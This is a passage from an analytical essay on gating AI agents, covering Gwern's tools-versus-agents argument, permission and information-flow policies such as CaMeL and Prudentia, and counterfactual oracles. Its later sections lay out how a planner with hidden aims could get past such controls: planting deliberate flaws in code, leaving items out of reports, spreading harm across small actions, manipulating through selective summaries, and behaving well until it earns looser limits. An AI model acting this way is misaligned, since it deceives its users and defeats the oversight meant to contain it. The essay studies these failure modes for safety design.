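In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own. One part would form theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could help with research, and it could also guard an ordinary agent by estimating how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocking those that are too risky. The proposal sets out a research plan but gives no completion rates, so nobody can compare its usefulness with that of Fides or CaMeL.

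Such a guard could recognise harms that nobody had written a rule for, but like any guard model, it would hold the authority itself. Small permitted risks also add up. If the guard allows any action with less than a 0.1% chance of harm, and an agent takes 1,000 independent actions just under that limit, the chance of at least one harmful result is about 63%.

### Why Gwern expected tools to lose

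Gwern's essay, from 2016, argues that people will abandon tools even if tools are safer. The argument has three main premises:

- A person who approves every action slows the system down, and this matters more as everything else gets faster.
- A system that chooses its own actions learns better than one that only answers questions.
- People want results more than advice, so those who use agents will outcompete those who use tools.

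All three were about a machine that advises and a person who acts. The argument changes a good deal if a fast gate replaces the person.

The premise about speed rests on Amdahl's law. If approval takes a fraction f of the total time, speeding up everything else cannot make the whole process more than 1/f times faster. Suppose a model takes 4 seconds to propose an action and a person takes 16 seconds to approve it, the median for the shortest prompts in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Then f is 0.8, and even an instant model would make the process only 1.25 times faster. With a gate that takes 5 milliseconds, f is about 0.00125 and the limit rises to about 800 times.

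Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where programs act within microseconds and a 5-millisecond delay would be far too long. A gate for trading would have to be very simple, perhaps a running total of the firm's losses. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose losses mounted before anyone could work out what had gone wrong. Even a simple limit in code would have reacted as quickly as the faulty program.

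The gate's own delay is usually the smallest part of the overhead. Gated agents can use several times as many tokens as unguarded ones, and they may spend minutes looking for another approach after a refusal. These delays come from particular designs, and better engineering can shrink them, but it can't make a person read faster.

Gwern also argues that people become a source of errors as AI improves. In games where people and chess programs played as teams, people at first added a lot by picking among the programs' suggestions. By around 2007, games were increasingly decided by the human partner's mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

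A gate doesn't enter the wrong move by mistake, but its rules can still hold back a strong chess player. A rule that blocks illegal moves handicaps no one, while a rule against giving up the queen might help a beginner but would severely handicap a grandmaster. Policies for agents include both kinds of rule. A spending limit reflects how much the user is willing to risk, so it remains reasonable however capable the agent becomes. A ban on unfamiliar websites substitutes for good judgement, so it reduces the agent's usefulness more as the agent's own judgement improves.

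### Learning by acting

The premise about learning is harder to answer. Suppose a system has to find the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a material fails. If it chooses each test, it can halve the range every time and get within one degree in 10 tests. If it only receives results from temperatures someone else picked at random, it will need about 1,000. In simple problems of this kind, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) chosen examples, compared with 1/ε random ones.

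Gwern gives many cases where letting a system choose helps, from picking training data to designing experiments. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Data from human experts also has gaps, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and so leave no record of their consequences. A tool trained on that data may fail badly when it faces an unusual situation.

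A gated agent, unlike a pure adviser, can learn from its own actions wherever the policy allows it to act. In a board game or a sandbox, mistakes do almost no harm, so the policy can allow nearly any action. With real customers and real money, the policy sometimes forbids the most informative experiments, and a faster gate doesn't change that.

Designs that hide data or fix the plan in advance lose more usefulness. Gwern contrasts fixed experiments with adaptive ones, which can stop early or change course as results come in. CaMeL is like a fixed experiment, which helps explain why it failed on AgentDyn.

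Gwern adds a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, so the best agent can match the best tool and sometimes beat it. The same reasoning ranks an ungated agent above a gated one. Let A be the set of all actions, P the smaller set that the policy permits, and u(a) the value of action a to the user. Then

max u(a) over A ≥ max u(a) over P.

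But it is equally true that

min u(a) over A ≤ min u(a) over P.

Removing the gate makes the best available action at least as good and the worst at least as bad. The proof covers only the best action and assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. But people install gates because they doubt that an agent will always choose well.

### Competition between strict and loose gates

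Gwern correctly predicted that companies would build agents because users want them, and the *If Anyone Builds It* page gives the same reason. Gwern's example was that people want to arrive without driving more than they want good driving directions. But this is a stronger objection to systems that only advise than to gated agents, which do carry out tasks such as booking a ticket.

Systems with strict gates now compete with systems with loose ones. If customers see refusals every day and disasters almost never, they will choose the company with the looser gate. The popularity of Claude Code's bypass mode suggests that this pressure is real. Gwern thought that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the move to agents in some places, but that the pressure would remain.

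Drexler was more optimistic about large decisions and argued that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic ones to AI. Amdahl's law supports this. If a company's directors spend one day a year choosing its strategy, handing that choice to an AI would save at most one day in 365. Handing over decisions that come up every few seconds would save much more time, so human approval is hardest to keep, and a gate most useful, for those decisions.

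### A planner with aims of its own

The discussion so far has assumed that the planner is trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues state that Prudentia, Fides and CaMeL all assume this too, along with a trustworthy user and tools, and that some of the outside data may be hostile. They add that label checks can't guard against a planner that invents facts or misunderstands the task, so the checks can replace human approval only as a defence against attackers. Better models should make fewer such mistakes. The older debate was instead about a planner with aims of its own, meaning one that consistently picks actions leading to an outcome nobody asked for.

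The label on the planner's output reflects only what the planner has read, which amounts to labelling the planner itself trusted. If developers labelled it untrusted instead, every call it proposed would be untrusted, since trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted. The trusted-action rule would then refuse every consequential call, leaving the agent safe but almost useless. Developers who distrust the planner therefore have to replace that rule with others that don't depend on who made the decision.

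The permitted-flow rule is one of these, because it applies regardless of who chose to send the data. However, the tested policies waived it for emails when the decision to send was trusted, so a planner that has read nothing untrusted could send a secret to anyone. To prevent this, the policy would have to require every recipient to be a permitted reader. The user would then have to give a further approval before the agent could send a private document to someone new.

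The table compares what each kind of protection still achieves.

| Protection | Against hostile outside text | Against a planner with its own aims |
|---|---|---|
| Menu of approved actions | Only listed actions can happen | The same |
| Plan or program written before reading | Text can't add an action | None, because the planner writes the plan |
| Trusted-action rule | Blocks decisions that text could have influenced | None while the planner reads only trusted data |
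| Permitted-flow rule, applied every time | Data go only to permitted readers | The same, but the choice of action can still reveal a secret |
| Spending limit signed by the user | Losses stop at the limit | The same |
| Sandbox | Damage stays inside it | The same, as long as the sandbox has no flaws |

The designs that keep the most usefulness often weaken the most with more capable systems, because they rely on a good plan. Menus and fixed limits still hold because people wrote them and code enforces them whatever the planner intended. Who writes the rules therefore matters more. When a model drafts the policy for each task, as in Progent, that same model could also be a planner with its own aims.

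The remaining guarantee, that nothing outside the policy happens, still limits the damage a planner can do. If the user has authorised two concert tickets for up to $200, even a bad planner can waste only $200. An agent confined to one folder can ruin only that folder. The user should judge a policy by the worst sequence of actions it allows, since a planner with its own aims may choose that sequence.

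A gate doesn't prevent the planner from doing bad work within the limits of the policy. The planner can write code with a deliberate flaw, leave a meeting out of the schedule it sends to the boss, or never send an urgent letter. It can also spread harm over many small actions unless the policy keeps a running total. Telling the planner the policy, which helped Prudentia complete more tasks, would also help such a planner find harmful actions that the rules don't forbid.

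The planner's aims matter much less where code can check the result, as Lean's kernel does for proofs.

### An adviser nobody can check

Taking away all the planner's tools would seem safer still. Suppose a town hires an engineer to manage its reservoir but doesn't let the engineer touch the sluices. Each morning the engineer proposes how much water to release, the council votes, and a gate blocks any release that would flood the town or drain the reservoir below a set level. Nobody on the council can follow the engineer's calculations, and after a year with no floods or shortages, the council approves every proposal.

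The councillors' vote adds nothing, because they could only make an honest engineer's plan worse, and they can't tell if the engineer secretly favours a farm downstream. The engineer therefore decides how much water to release, within the gate's two limits. The council could tighten those limits, but the town may need any release they rule out in an unusual year.

Judging the engineer by results works better if the results come quickly. If a bad release causes trouble within a week, the council gets about 50 tests a year. But if the releases slowly weaken the dam, the council may find out 20 years too late. The council might also hire a second engineer to check the first, which helps only if the two don't share the same interests or make the same mistakes.

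An adviser can mislead without stating anything false. Gwern cites Stuart Armstrong's point that a summary can leave out a plan's main drawback or describe the plan in the most attractive way. People also check less as they come to trust the adviser, so they are more likely to accept bad advice after a long run of good advice.

An adviser can also cause harm without having bad aims. Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model of a harmless tool, but Gwern points out that its directions matter only because many drivers follow them, which changes the traffic. Each driver may still get the fastest route available while the roads become slower for everyone. A gate on the app's tools would not prevent this, because the app changes traffic just by displaying routes.

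Drexler responds by proposing a change in what developers optimise. Let v be the value of a plan if the client carries it out, and let q be the chance that the client accepts it, which depends on how the adviser words it. If a rejected plan is worth nothing, training on actual results rewards q × v, and therefore rewards persuasive wording. Training on v alone removes that reward. The adviser could then list several options with their costs, benefits and risks and leave the choice to the client.

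This removes one incentive to manipulate, but somebody still has to estimate v, which is hard if nobody can evaluate the plan. Drexler also accepts that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons. Developers who train a chatbot on its users' ratings reward something close to q.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong later proposed a more drastic remedy, the counterfactual oracle. Suppose the council wants to know the reservoir's level a month from now:

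1. The oracle writes a forecast, and software seals it.
2. The software makes a random draw. With a small probability, it keeps the forecast sealed, so that no person ever reads it.
3. In those cases, the software waits a month, measures the level and scores the forecast. Training uses only these scores.
4. In all other cases, the council reads the forecast and the oracle gets no score.

A forecast is scored only if it influenced nobody, so training never rewards a forecast for alarming the council into a release that makes the forecast come true.

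The method makes the oracle much less useful. If the software seals 1% of forecasts and the council asks one question a day, the oracle gets fewer than four scores a year. Sealing half of them would give plenty of scores, but the council would lose half its forecasts. The method also works only for questions whose answers software can measure later, so the council can't use it to learn whether a plan is fair or a design is beautiful.

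The oracle also can't predict what will happen if the council follows its advice, because in every scored case nobody has read the advice. It can forecast how high the water will rise if the council hears nothing. This is a useful warning, but the council then has to work out what to do. The oracle could predict what plan the town's engineers would produce after a month of work, but scoring that prediction requires the engineers to do the work whenever the software seals the answer.

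Armstrong also suggested letting an oracle choose only from a short list of answers that people have vetted in advance, much like the fixed categories that Willison allows a reader to return. The list limits what the oracle can do to its users, but it also prevents the oracle from proposing anything they hadn't already thought of.

Both methods lose most of the value of a brilliant adviser. They suit forecasts and choices among known options, but not open-ended requests for a plan, which is what people most often want from an agent.

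### Better planners and bigger requests

Prudentia's results with GPT-5 showed that more capable planners lose less usefulness when the gate stays the same. But users will probably give better agents longer jobs, which have more steps that could be refused.

Suppose a planner finds a permitted way to do each step 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will finish 60% of ten-step jobs. A better planner that manages 98% will finish 82% of them. If users respond by giving it longer jobs, its completion rate will fall back to 60% at about 25 steps and to 45% at 40 steps. Real refusals aren't independent, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly longer jobs can offset better planning.

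Vague requests cause a different problem. "Pay this invoice, up to $300" contains nearly everything needed to write the gate's policy, but "Sort out my finances" leaves open which accounts the agent may use and which subscriptions it may cancel. A strict policy would block much of the work, however skilled the planner, while a policy loose enough to allow the work would also let a planner with its own aims do a great deal of damage.

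Karnofsky's idea of relaxing review gradually, one area at a time, is one way to choose between the two. A company might raise an agent's payment limit from $50 to $500 after 1,000 correct payments. If the payments are independent, a perfect record puts the error rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This is good evidence about honest mistakes but much weaker evidence about a planner with aims of its own, because such a planner would pay the first 1,000 invoices correctly to get the higher limit.
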